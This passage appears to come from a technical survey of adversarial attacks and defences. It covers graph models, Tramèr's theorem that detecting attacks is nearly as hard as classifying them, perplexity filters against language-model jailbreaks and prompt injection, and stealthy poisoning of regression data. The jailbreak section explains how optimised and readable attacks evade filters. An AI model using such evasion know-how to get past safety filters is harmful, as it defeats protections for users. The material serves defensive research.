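Detection was also weak on two other models, OpenGraph and AnyGraph, where the best detectors had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.67. The attack on these models worked along directions in which clean data already vary widely, so large changes remained plausible. As with correlated house prices, the defender has little protection when the most damaging direction is also one of the most variable.

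Kumar and Mishra tried another attack that pushes a node's representation into the region of a wrong class instead of just across the boundary. On GraphAny, this made attacked nodes look more typical of a class than clean nodes did, so a test based on separate class densities did worse than chance. But the attack removed only 1.5% of correct predictions, against 38% for an ordinary attack of the same size. On GFT, it removed 66%, more than the ordinary attack, and largely evaded the tests based on classes and on the model's internal codes. A two-sided test on the overall density still had an AUC of 0.85, which shows that a representation can look normal for the wrong class but unusual for the data as a whole.

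The defences that tried to correct the attacked predictions all failed once the attacker adapted. For example, standardising GraphAny's representation cut attack success from 0.38 to 0.11, but an attacker who knew about the standardisation raised it to 0.39. Detection looks easier than correction in these experiments, and many researchers have assumed it is easier in general.

### Detecting attacks is almost as hard as resisting them

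A detector only has to reject an attacked input, while a robust classifier has to label it correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are equivalent, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the attack.

A classifier that can also reject inputs is robust with detection at distance $\epsilon$ on a genuine input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr turns such a classifier into one that never rejects inputs and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

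Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier returns its label. If not, the classifier searches for any input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of $x'$. When the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whatever $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

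$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac\epsilon2+\frac\epsilon2=\epsilon.$$

The detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ and has accepted $x'$, so its label for $x'$ must be correct. The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ and adds a detector that rejects any input within $\epsilon/2$ of another that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an altered input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ passes. The point halfway between the two is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. It has the same label as the altered input, because that input passed, and it has the correct label, because the classifier is robust around $x$. The altered input's label is therefore correct. The drawback for ordinary users is that the detector may reject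 every genuine input on which the classifier isn't robust.

### Checking claims about detectors

The result lets a reader compare claims about detectors with the better-tested record of robust classifiers. When a paper reports only error rates, Tramèr uses a cautious lower bound on accuracy with detection:

$$1-\text{false-alarm rate}-\text{missed-attack rate}-\text{error on clean data}.$$

The paper applies this to 14 published detectors, 12 of which implied a classifier far more robust than any known in 2021. For one of these, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, the published results on CIFAR-10 imply an accuracy of at least 81% when the attacker can change each pixel value by 20/255. That in turn implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Another detector implied 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier.

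Most of these papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. One paper claimed that its detector for handwritten digits resisted changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can replace many digits with genuine images of other digits, which no density test could reject.

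The trained verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far passes the same check. On CIFAR-10, it had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and accepted 57.2% of attacked images, and the classifier was wrong on 7.0% of clean ones. These rates give a bound of about 30%, which implies a classifier with 30% accuracy against changes of 4/255. That is well below the 79% that existing classifiers reached in 2021, so the claim is believable. There is also much room for improvement, because the reverse construction turns a classifier with 79% accuracy at 4/255 into a detector with 79% accuracy at 8/255, if computing time doesn't matter.

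The main limit of the result is computing time. For a neural network, searching for a nearby accepted input is computationally intractable, so the theorem doesn't rule out practical detectors that are better than practical classifiers. Tramèr argues that implausibly good results from a detector should still arouse suspicion, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. However, no one has proved that extra computing power at test time can't help.

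The comparison is less informative for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of their accuracy. A defender with unlimited computing time could certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby input, so a better certificate for an inefficient classifier would not be surprising. Even so, the certified results available at the time closely matched the theorem. The best certified classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

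The theorem also requires the distance between inputs to be a metric. It does not cover an attacker who sticks a patch on part of an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it changes, violates the triangle inequality. The theorem applies only to inputs that have a correct label and attacks that stay close to the original input. It does not cover attacks that move the data a long way, as reporting false meter readings or reflecting Gaussian evidence may do.

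## Language models that screen prompts by how probable the text is

An attacker who prompts a language model can send any text that fits the model's length limit. Tramèr's theorem does not apply, because the prompt does not have to stay close to an original input. The defender can still test how probable the text is, which takes little computation because language models already assign probabilities to text.

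The main threat is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. The measure of impact is attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The usual measure of detectability is perplexity.

### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token $x_t$ a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

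$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right).$$

A text with a perplexity of 12 is as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter flags prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, which makes it a density test with a correction for length. The correction, dividing by the number of tokens $n$, is needed because the probability of a text falls with every token, so a test on raw probability would flag almost any long prompt.

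The machine-optimised jailbreaks of 2023 had very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They added about 20 tokens to a harmful request, and an optimiser chose the tokens that made the model most likely to comply. The objective did not reward readable text, so the result was a jumble of word fragments and punctuation in which almost every token was improbable.

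### Why filters score windows

Suppose a prompt has 480 ordinary tokens with a mean log-probability of −2.5 and 20 attack tokens with a mean of −10. The mean over all 500 is −2.8, so the attack string raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only from about 12 to 16. A window that covers just the 20 attack tokens has a perplexity of about 22,000. The string is easier to detect in a short prompt, because adding it to a request of only 20 ordinary tokens would raise the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 520.

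Short windows need a much higher threshold than long ones, but long windows dilute the attack string with ordinary text. Suppose the log-probabilities of ordinary tokens are independent, with a standard deviation of 3. An ordinary 20-token window four standard deviations above the average then has a perplexity of about 180, while an equally unusual 5-token window has one of about 2,600. A 40-token window that contains the whole attack string has a perplexity of only 520. A 20-token window that covers just half of the string has a perplexity no higher, which is a reason to let windows overlap. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* applies the idea to single tokens, using the neighbouring tokens as context.

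Windows also create more opportunities for false alarms. If a filter flags a prompt when any of $N$ independent windows exceeds the threshold, and each does so by chance with probability $p$, the false-alarm rate is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 1%, a prompt of 25 windows has a 22% chance of a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which studies a different windowed detector, gives a rate of 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. To keep the rate at 1% for 25 windows, $p$ would have to be about 0.04%. Neighbouring windows tend to have similar scores, so the true false-alarm rate is probably lower than the formula gives, but it still rises with length.

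Some legitimate text is also hard to predict, such as a line of code, a list of unfamiliar names or a quotation in another language within a long English email. Such a passage has little effect on the score for the whole prompt, but it may look like an attack when a window covers it alone. If the scoring model learned mostly from English text, people who write in other languages are the most likely to be flagged.

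### The first filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored 1,407 machine-made attack prompts with GPT-2, a small language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. A few scored below 18 because they still contained the optimiser's starting string, a row of exclamation marks, which is very easy to predict. Nobody had shown that those prompts worked, but a threshold that rejects only high-perplexity text would have passed them, just as density tests on images pass inputs that are too typical.

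Some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts in the comparison set had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks, especially short phrases with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. Since the attacks were long and many of the high-perplexity ordinary prompts were short, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of 359 working-style attack strings in the test set. The paper combines detections and false alarms into one score, but working backwards from it suggests that the classifier raised about one false alarm in 26,000 ordinary prompts, while a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000 raised a few dozen. The classifier caught none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

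Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five chat models with about seven billion parameters each. At most 1% of the attack prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the filter with 10-token windows. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 16% across models for the windowed filter. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a rate of 8.9% would mean about 89 false alarms for each attack caught.

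The threshold probably explains why these rates are so much higher than Alon and Kamfonas's. Jain and colleagues set it at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, and many ordinary prompts have a higher perplexity than that. They considered rejecting so many users untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

### What low perplexity cost the attacker in 2023

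Jain and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that optimised a weighted sum of two goals, making the model comply and keeping perplexity low, as in the Gaussian case. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, the strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attack was about as effective as sending the harmful request without a string, and larger weights weakened it further.

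A second experiment with the same weight was less favourable to the defender. Strings of the original length succeeded 32% of the time, and 17% of them passed the windowed filter. If success and detection are independent, about 5% of attempts would succeed undetected. In the attacker's best setting, 52% of strings succeeded and 32% passed the filter, so the same assumption gives about 17%. Without a filter or a penalty, the original attack had succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna, one of the five models.

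The filter greatly hindered the attacker, but perhaps only because the optimiser was poor. Text attacks have to swap whole tokens, which is harder to optimise than smoothly adjusting the pixel values of an image. The attack already needed 513,000 model evaluations, and Jain and colleagues left open whether better optimisers would overcome the filter. A measured Pareto front contains only the attacks that a particular search found, so the true front may be much better for the attacker.

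*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 inputs before and after a newer attack on a text classifier. The attack raised average perplexity in only nine of them and maximum perplexity in only two. Perplexity varied so much between inputs that any threshold for flagging attacks would have produced many false alarms or many misses.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Fluent attacks exist, and they weaken the filter. Recent evaluations therefore give very different results for readable and unreadable text.

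*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who hide instructions in material that a model retrieves, such as an email. A perplexity filter caught 75% of unreadable attack strings on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms, and 68% on Gemini 1.5 Pro with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 90% of strings designed on another model and reused against Pro, with a false-alarm rate of 0.56%. The filter worked best with windows of 20 tokens, catching 81% with no false alarms and 90.5% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

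One false alarm in 178 emails would give a rate of 0.56%, so the set of benign emails may have been small and the rates near zero imprecise. The attackers also made no attempt to keep perplexity low, and the filter did poorly against readable attacks. Shi and colleagues expect more false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that trained detectors with low false-alarm rates on one kind of data can have high rates on another. One detector flagged 0.5% of web pages but 67% of the harmless outputs from one set of software tools.

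*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. Its filter scores 16-token windows and uses a threshold that blocks 1% of 805 general instructions. The table shows the filter's effect on 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B.

| Form of the request | Share the filter blocked | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
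| Plain | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| With an unreadable string | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Readable attack | 0% | 74% | 72% |

The filter blocked none of the 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, so it disrupted users much less than in 2023. Its perfect result against unreadable text is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 100 prompts in that test contained the same string.

The readable attacks came from an adaptive attacker, who could use only prompts that passed the filter. This restriction lowered attack success by two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The comparison slightly understates the restriction's effect, because this attacker started from prompts that already worked and then searched further. But a second, quite different kind of readable attack performed similarly, succeeding 24% of the time with the filter and 22% without it. On Llama-2, a model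 that refuses more readily, the corresponding rates for the first kind were 18% and 15%.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a filter with 10-token windows on readable jailbreaks that were already public. It flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks. The records cover only 100 different prompts, each paired with six models and five thresholds, and the target model shouldn't affect how probable a prompt is. With no detections in 100 prompts, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%. Pratap and colleagues also say that no threshold could catch these attacks without rejecting most harmless prompts, but they did not measure how often the filter flagged harmless prompts.

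The trade-off that Jain and colleagues measured therefore now applies only to attackers who depend on unreadable strings. Attackers who can use readable text can get past the filter with almost no loss of impact. The best evidence for this comes from two small models released in 2023. More recent models may be harder to jailbreak, but that would be because of their training, not the filter.

### Why probable text can still be harmful

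The probability a language model assigns to a text measures how closely it resembles the model's training text, which in practice mostly means how fluent it is. Novels, news reports and textbooks describe crimes and dangerous substances in ordinary sentences, so a harmful request written in ordinary prose can also be probable. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold so that every plainly worded harmful request would pass.

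In the attacks of 2023, the tokens that made the model comply were also the improbable ones, so an attacker could not easily make the prompt look probable without weakening the attack. A readable attack works through its meaning, which can be expressed in many ways, so an attacker can choose a probable wording. Screening with a better language model would not restore the trade-off, because that model would also assign a high probability to well-written harmful text.

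A classifier trained on both harmful and harmless examples can use the meaning of the text. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested one, a guard model with eight billion parameters. It blocked 96% to 98% of the prompts in each row of the table and cut the success rate of readable attacks from 74% to 3%, but 19% of the second kind of readable attack still succeeded. With the guard in place, 26% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones went unanswered, compared with 8% when Vicuna had no defence or only the perplexity filter.

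Perplexity filters are still used to check for unreadable text, which takes little computation. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* describes two that developers can switch on in its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, both using a version of GPT-2. One combines perplexity with the length of the prompt, and the other separately scores the beginning and end of the prompt, where an added string is most likely to be. Shi and colleagues point out that such a filter may need no extra computation, because a model already calculates the probabilities of the tokens when it processes a prompt.

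## Poisoned training data that stay close to the genuine data

A perplexity filter scores each prompt with a language model that the attacker can't change. An attacker who corrupts training data can also change the defender's model of normal data, because the defender learns that model from the same data.

The attacker can also make each corrupted point less conspicuous by corrupting more of them. Suppose a defender estimates an average from a large set of values with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker wants to raise the estimate by 0.3 by replacing some of the values. If the attacker replaces 3% of them, each false value must be 10 standard deviations above the true average. Replacing 10% reduces this distance to 3 standard deviations, and replacing 30% reduces it to 1. A density test fitted to clean data, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would flag every false value in the first two cases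 and none in the third.

A defender with 100 values known to be genuine could still notice the third attack, because a difference of 0.3 between their average and the training data's average is about three standard errors. Without such values, the defender can't tell that the average has moved.

Poisoning can do great damage when the attacker doesn't need to hide. In 2018, the developers of a defence called TRIM attacked a regression that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half the patients.

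### Choosing points by retraining the model

The 2026 paper *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González, Spencer and Lupu, adds the risk of detection to the attacker's problem. The attacker chooses the poisoned points $D_p$ to solve

$$\max_{D_p}\;\alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}},w^*)-(1-\alpha)\,R(D_p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*\in\arg\min_w L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\,w),$$

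where $L$ is the mean squared error, $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the genuine training data and $D_{\text{val}}$ is a separate clean set. The constraint represents the defender, who trains a model $w^*$ on the mixed data. Impact is that model's error on clean data, $R$ is the detection risk, and $\alpha$ is the weight on impact. An attacker with $\alpha=1$ ignores detection, and one with $\alpha=0.1$ cares mostly about hiding.

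The attacker's optimisation problem contains a second one, the defender's training. Solving the two together is NP-hard, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues look for a local optimum. They use copies of genuine records as the initial poisoned points and train the model for a few dozen steps. They then work backwards through those steps to calculate how a small change in each poisoned point would alter the attacker's objective. They move the points in the direction that most improves it, keep every value within its allowed range and repeat. They add poisoned points in batches of about 7.5% of the training set and fix each batch before optimising the next.

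### Detection risk as a band around the clean line

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measure risk by prediction error under a model trained on clean data, not by the density of the input. They shift the clean regression line up and down by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of its residuals, and multiply the errors of the poisoned points under the two shifted lines:

$$R(D_p)=L(D_p,w_+)\,L(D_p,w_-).$$

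For a single point at a vertical distance $e$ from the clean line, this gives a risk of $R=(e^2-\sigma^2)^2$. The risk is $\sigma^4$ if the point is on the line, zero if it is one standard deviation above or below, and $64\sigma^4$ if it is three standard deviations away.

If the noise is Gaussian, prediction error determines how probable a label is given its features. Compared with a point on the line, a point at distance $e$ has a log-density that is lower by $D=e^2/2\sigma^2$, so

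$$R=\sigma^4(2D-1)^2.$$

The risk is lowest at $D=\tfrac12$, the average for genuine points. For a single point, the function therefore works like the typicality test for images, because it penalises both fitting too well and fitting too badly.

The log-density of a whole record is the log-density of its features plus that of its label given the features, but $R$ includes only the second term. A record with very unusual features therefore counts as safe if it lies near the regression line. Such records also pull hardest on the slope, so the attacker gets some impact without added risk under $R$.

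The function also gives odd results for batches, because $L$ averages over the points before the multiplication. A poisoned batch in which every point is one standard deviation above the line has a risk of zero, lower than the roughly $4\sigma^4$ of a batch of genuine points, which fall on both sides of the line. A defender who knew the clean line could still detect the attack by averaging the residuals of the whole training set. In the loan data described below, one such batch of 252 points among 3,361 would move that average by more than four standard errors.

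### Why the two objectives need rescaling

A simpler risk function would be the squared distance from the clean line, but it would give the attacker an all-or-nothing choice. If the features are fixed, the damage also grows roughly with $e^2$, so the objective is $e^2$ times a constant. The attacker then does best either to leave the point on the line or to push it to the limit of its range, as in the Gaussian attack when the true evidence is at the mean. With the band function, the best distance satisfies

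$$e^2=\sigma^2+\frac{\alpha k}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

where $k$ is the damage per unit of $e^2$. The poisoned point moves outwards gradually as $\alpha$ rises.

Lowering $\alpha$ did not move the poisoned points gradually towards the genuine data until Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescaled the objectives. Far from the line, the risk grows with the fourth power of distance and the damage only with the square, so the risk dominates at almost any weight. In a synthetic example, the poisoned points were outliers at $\alpha=1$ but lay among the genuine points at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The paper therefore divides the risk by the largest value it reaches in an attack with $\alpha=1$, and the damage by the model's error after the previous batch. With both changes, the points moved smoothly between the extremes.

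The rescaling makes $\alpha$ hard to compare between datasets, as with the weights in the Gaussian attack. It can also change the meaning of $\alpha$ during a single attack, because the same added error has less weight as the model's error grows. Later batches should therefore stay closer to the genuine data than earlier ones.

### Results against three defences

The experiments use four datasets: interest rates on Lending Club loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The training sets range from 253 records for Boston to 9,868 for appliances, and the attacker corrupts up to 45% of the records. The target is a linear regression or, for the loan and heart data, a small neural network with two hidden layers.

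Carnerero-Cano and colleagues first tested three existing defences:

- TRIM fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model to those points and repeats until the fit settles.
- Huber regression keeps every point but penalises large errors linearly instead of quadratically, so outliers have less pull.
- SEVER removes points whose gradients, meaning their pull on the model's parameters, stand out in the direction where gradients vary most.

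Without a defence, the model's error rose with $\alpha$ on every dataset, so hiding the poisoned data somewhat reduced the damage it did. The neural networks had larger errors under attack than the linear regressions.

The paper reports each defence's gain, the percentage by which it reduces the undefended model's error. Against the attack with $\alpha=1$, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data were poisoned, and increased the error above that. At $\alpha=0.1$, most defences had a negative gain, so training on the poisoned data without them would have given a lower error. Huber regression did poorly at every $\alpha$ except on the appliance data. Most defences also failed to protect the neural networks against attackers who considered detection.

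The defences' settings probably make them look worse at low levels of poisoning. Because the attacks poisoned up to 45% of the data, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences to reject 40% of the points. When only 7.5% of the data are poisoned, such a defence discards at least 32 genuine points out of every 100, even if it finds all the poisoned ones.

### How a defence can do worse than none

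The rejection rate is only part of the problem, as the example of the average shows. The table gives the error in the defender's estimate, in standard deviations of the genuine data, for a large dataset in which all the false values are equal. The trimming columns give the error when the defender uses TRIM's procedure, starting from the average of all the data. The last column gives the error with BayesClean, the paper's own defence, which the next part explains.

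| False values | No defence | Trim the exact number of false values | Trim 40% | BayesClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, one standard deviation above the mean | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 30%, one standard deviation above | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 30%, two standard deviations above | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 30%, ten standard deviations above | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.27 |

In the second row, the first fit is 0.3. The false values are 0.7 away from it, while genuine values below −0.4 are further away. TRIM discards many of those genuine values, which moves the next fit towards the false values and makes more genuine values look like outliers. When TRIM discards 40% of the data, it ends up keeping every false value and only 43% of the genuine ones. Half the remaining data are then false, compared with 30% before.

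This can happen even when the defence is given the exact number of false values. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM that number in a synthetic regression, and it began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data. The guarantee that TRIM's developers proved for its ideal solution covers only the genuine points that the final model fits best. With 30% poisoning, those are 57% of the genuine points, the same ones that trimming keeps in the second row.

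Huber regression discards no data but can also increase the error. With its usual cut-off of 1.35 standard deviations, it gives an error of 0.34 in the second row instead of 0.30, because it reduces the influence of genuine values in the tails but not of the false values. It has also failed against attackers who didn't hide. In TRIM's original tests, an attack raised the error of one house-price model 60-fold, and Huber regression made that error 3.3 times larger still.

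TRIM usually kept the error in those tests within 1% of its level on clean data. But the attacks were designed to do as much damage as possible, which tends to make poisoned points outliers, so the results are only weak evidence of how well TRIM would work against a stealthier attacker.

Carnerero Cano (2024), in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, gives a measure of when the assumption behind such defences breaks down. A model's "poisonability" is the number of poisoned points at which they and the clean points have the same mean error on the poisoned model. For an average, if the false values lie $a$ standard deviations above the mean, with $a\ge1$, this happens at a share of

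$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac1{a^2}\right).$$

That is 49.5% when $a$ is 10, 37.5% when it is 2, and zero when it is 1. An attacker therefore needs fewer poisoned points to overturn the assumption that poisoned data have larger errors when those points are less conspicuous. Trimming can fail at even lower percentages, as it does at 30% in the third row, because it ranks individual points instead of comparing averages.

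The percentage gains make hiding look more rewarding than it is. Since the genuine values have a variance of 1, the mean squared error of a prediction is 1 plus the square of the error in the table. In the second row, trimming 40% raises the mean squared error from 1.09 to 1.71, a gain of −57%. In the last row, trimming lowers it from 10 to 1, a gain of 90%. TRIM therefore prevents the worst damage and leaves the attacker with less harmful attacks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that some defences aren't worth using, but a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect might accept a mean squared error of 1.71 to avoid one of 10.

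### Rejecting points by predictive variance

BayesClean tries to avoid having to guess how many points to reject. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every prediction a mean $\mu$ and a variance

$$s^2=\hat\beta^{-1}+x^T\Sigma_{\text{post}}\,x.$$

The first term is the noise estimated from the data, and the second is the uncertainty in the regression coefficients, whose covariance is $\Sigma_{\text{post}}$. BayesClean accepts points close to the predicted mean, flags those further out for inspection and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the limits are $0.5s$ and $1.5s$, and the defence also rejects flagged points. Poisoned points that don't follow the genuine pattern raise the noise estimate, which widens the band of accepted points.

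The paper's formula doesn't quite match this description. It accepts a point when $|y|\le|\mu+0.5s|$, which for a positive prediction would accept values far below the prediction. The table above uses the condition the description implies, $|y-\mu|\le0.5s$.

Even when the data are clean and Gaussian, BayesClean discards 62% of them, because only 38% lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction. The defender no longer chooses how many points to reject, and the fixed limits largely determine the number instead.

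In the paper's tests on linear regression, BayesClean did about as well as the other defences against small, aggressive attacks. It did better than most of them once more than 20% to 30% of the data were poisoned, including when the attacker tried to hide. TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly worked when a small share of the data was poisoned but did worse at higher shares, while BayesClean's gain was steadier and sometimes rose with the share. On neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but negative gains were common. BayesClean's developers ran these tests themselves, using the same two limits on every dataset.

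The example of the average suggests why BayesClean is steady and why it may not recover the right answer. In the second row of the table, it rejects every false value, yet the error falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. It centres its band on the poisoned fit, so it keeps only the genuine values that agree with that fit. Because it makes one pass, the error does not grow as it does with TRIM, but the defence also cannot correct itself. Against obvious outliers, it does worse than trimming, with an error of 1.27 instead of 0. BayesClean could reduce the error more in a real regression, which has many features and where the poisoned points may not all shift the fit in the same direction.

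The comparison includes DUTI, a defence that addresses the problem more directly by using a small set of trusted records, known to be clean and about 3% of the size of the training set. It performed well on every dataset except Boston, where it failed, possibly because it had only eight trusted records for a model with 13 features.

### What the attacker needs to know and control

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who has the genuine training data and knows the model, but an attacker may not need that much. In TRIM's original tests, attackers also designed their points on a substitute training set, and in ten of twelve comparisons this caused between 89% and 130% of the error caused by the same attack designed on the genuine data. Those attackers weren't trying to avoid detection, though, and one who was would also have to estimate the clean line and the width of the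 band.

The share of poisoned data is a more serious restriction. The defences fail most clearly when the attacker supplies at least a fifth of the training set, which is about 50 records for the Boston dataset but nearly 2,000 for the appliances dataset. An attacker could plausibly supply that much when the data come from a few sensors or from anonymous contributors, but this is much less likely when one company collects its own records. In *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) found that attacks on several popular types of model become effective only above a threshold share of poisoned data, even when the attacks don't have to stay hidden. Making each point less conspicuous should raise the share an attacker needs to do the same damage.

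The tests also favour the attacker by leaving out checks that could catch poisoned records. None of the defences checks how probable a whole record is, so unusual features count against a record only if they also produce a large error or gradient. The search keeps each value within its range, but the paper doesn't describe any step that limits a record to one value for each categorical feature. A poisoned loan record could therefore belong partly to one state and partly to another, and a basic check of the entries would reject it.
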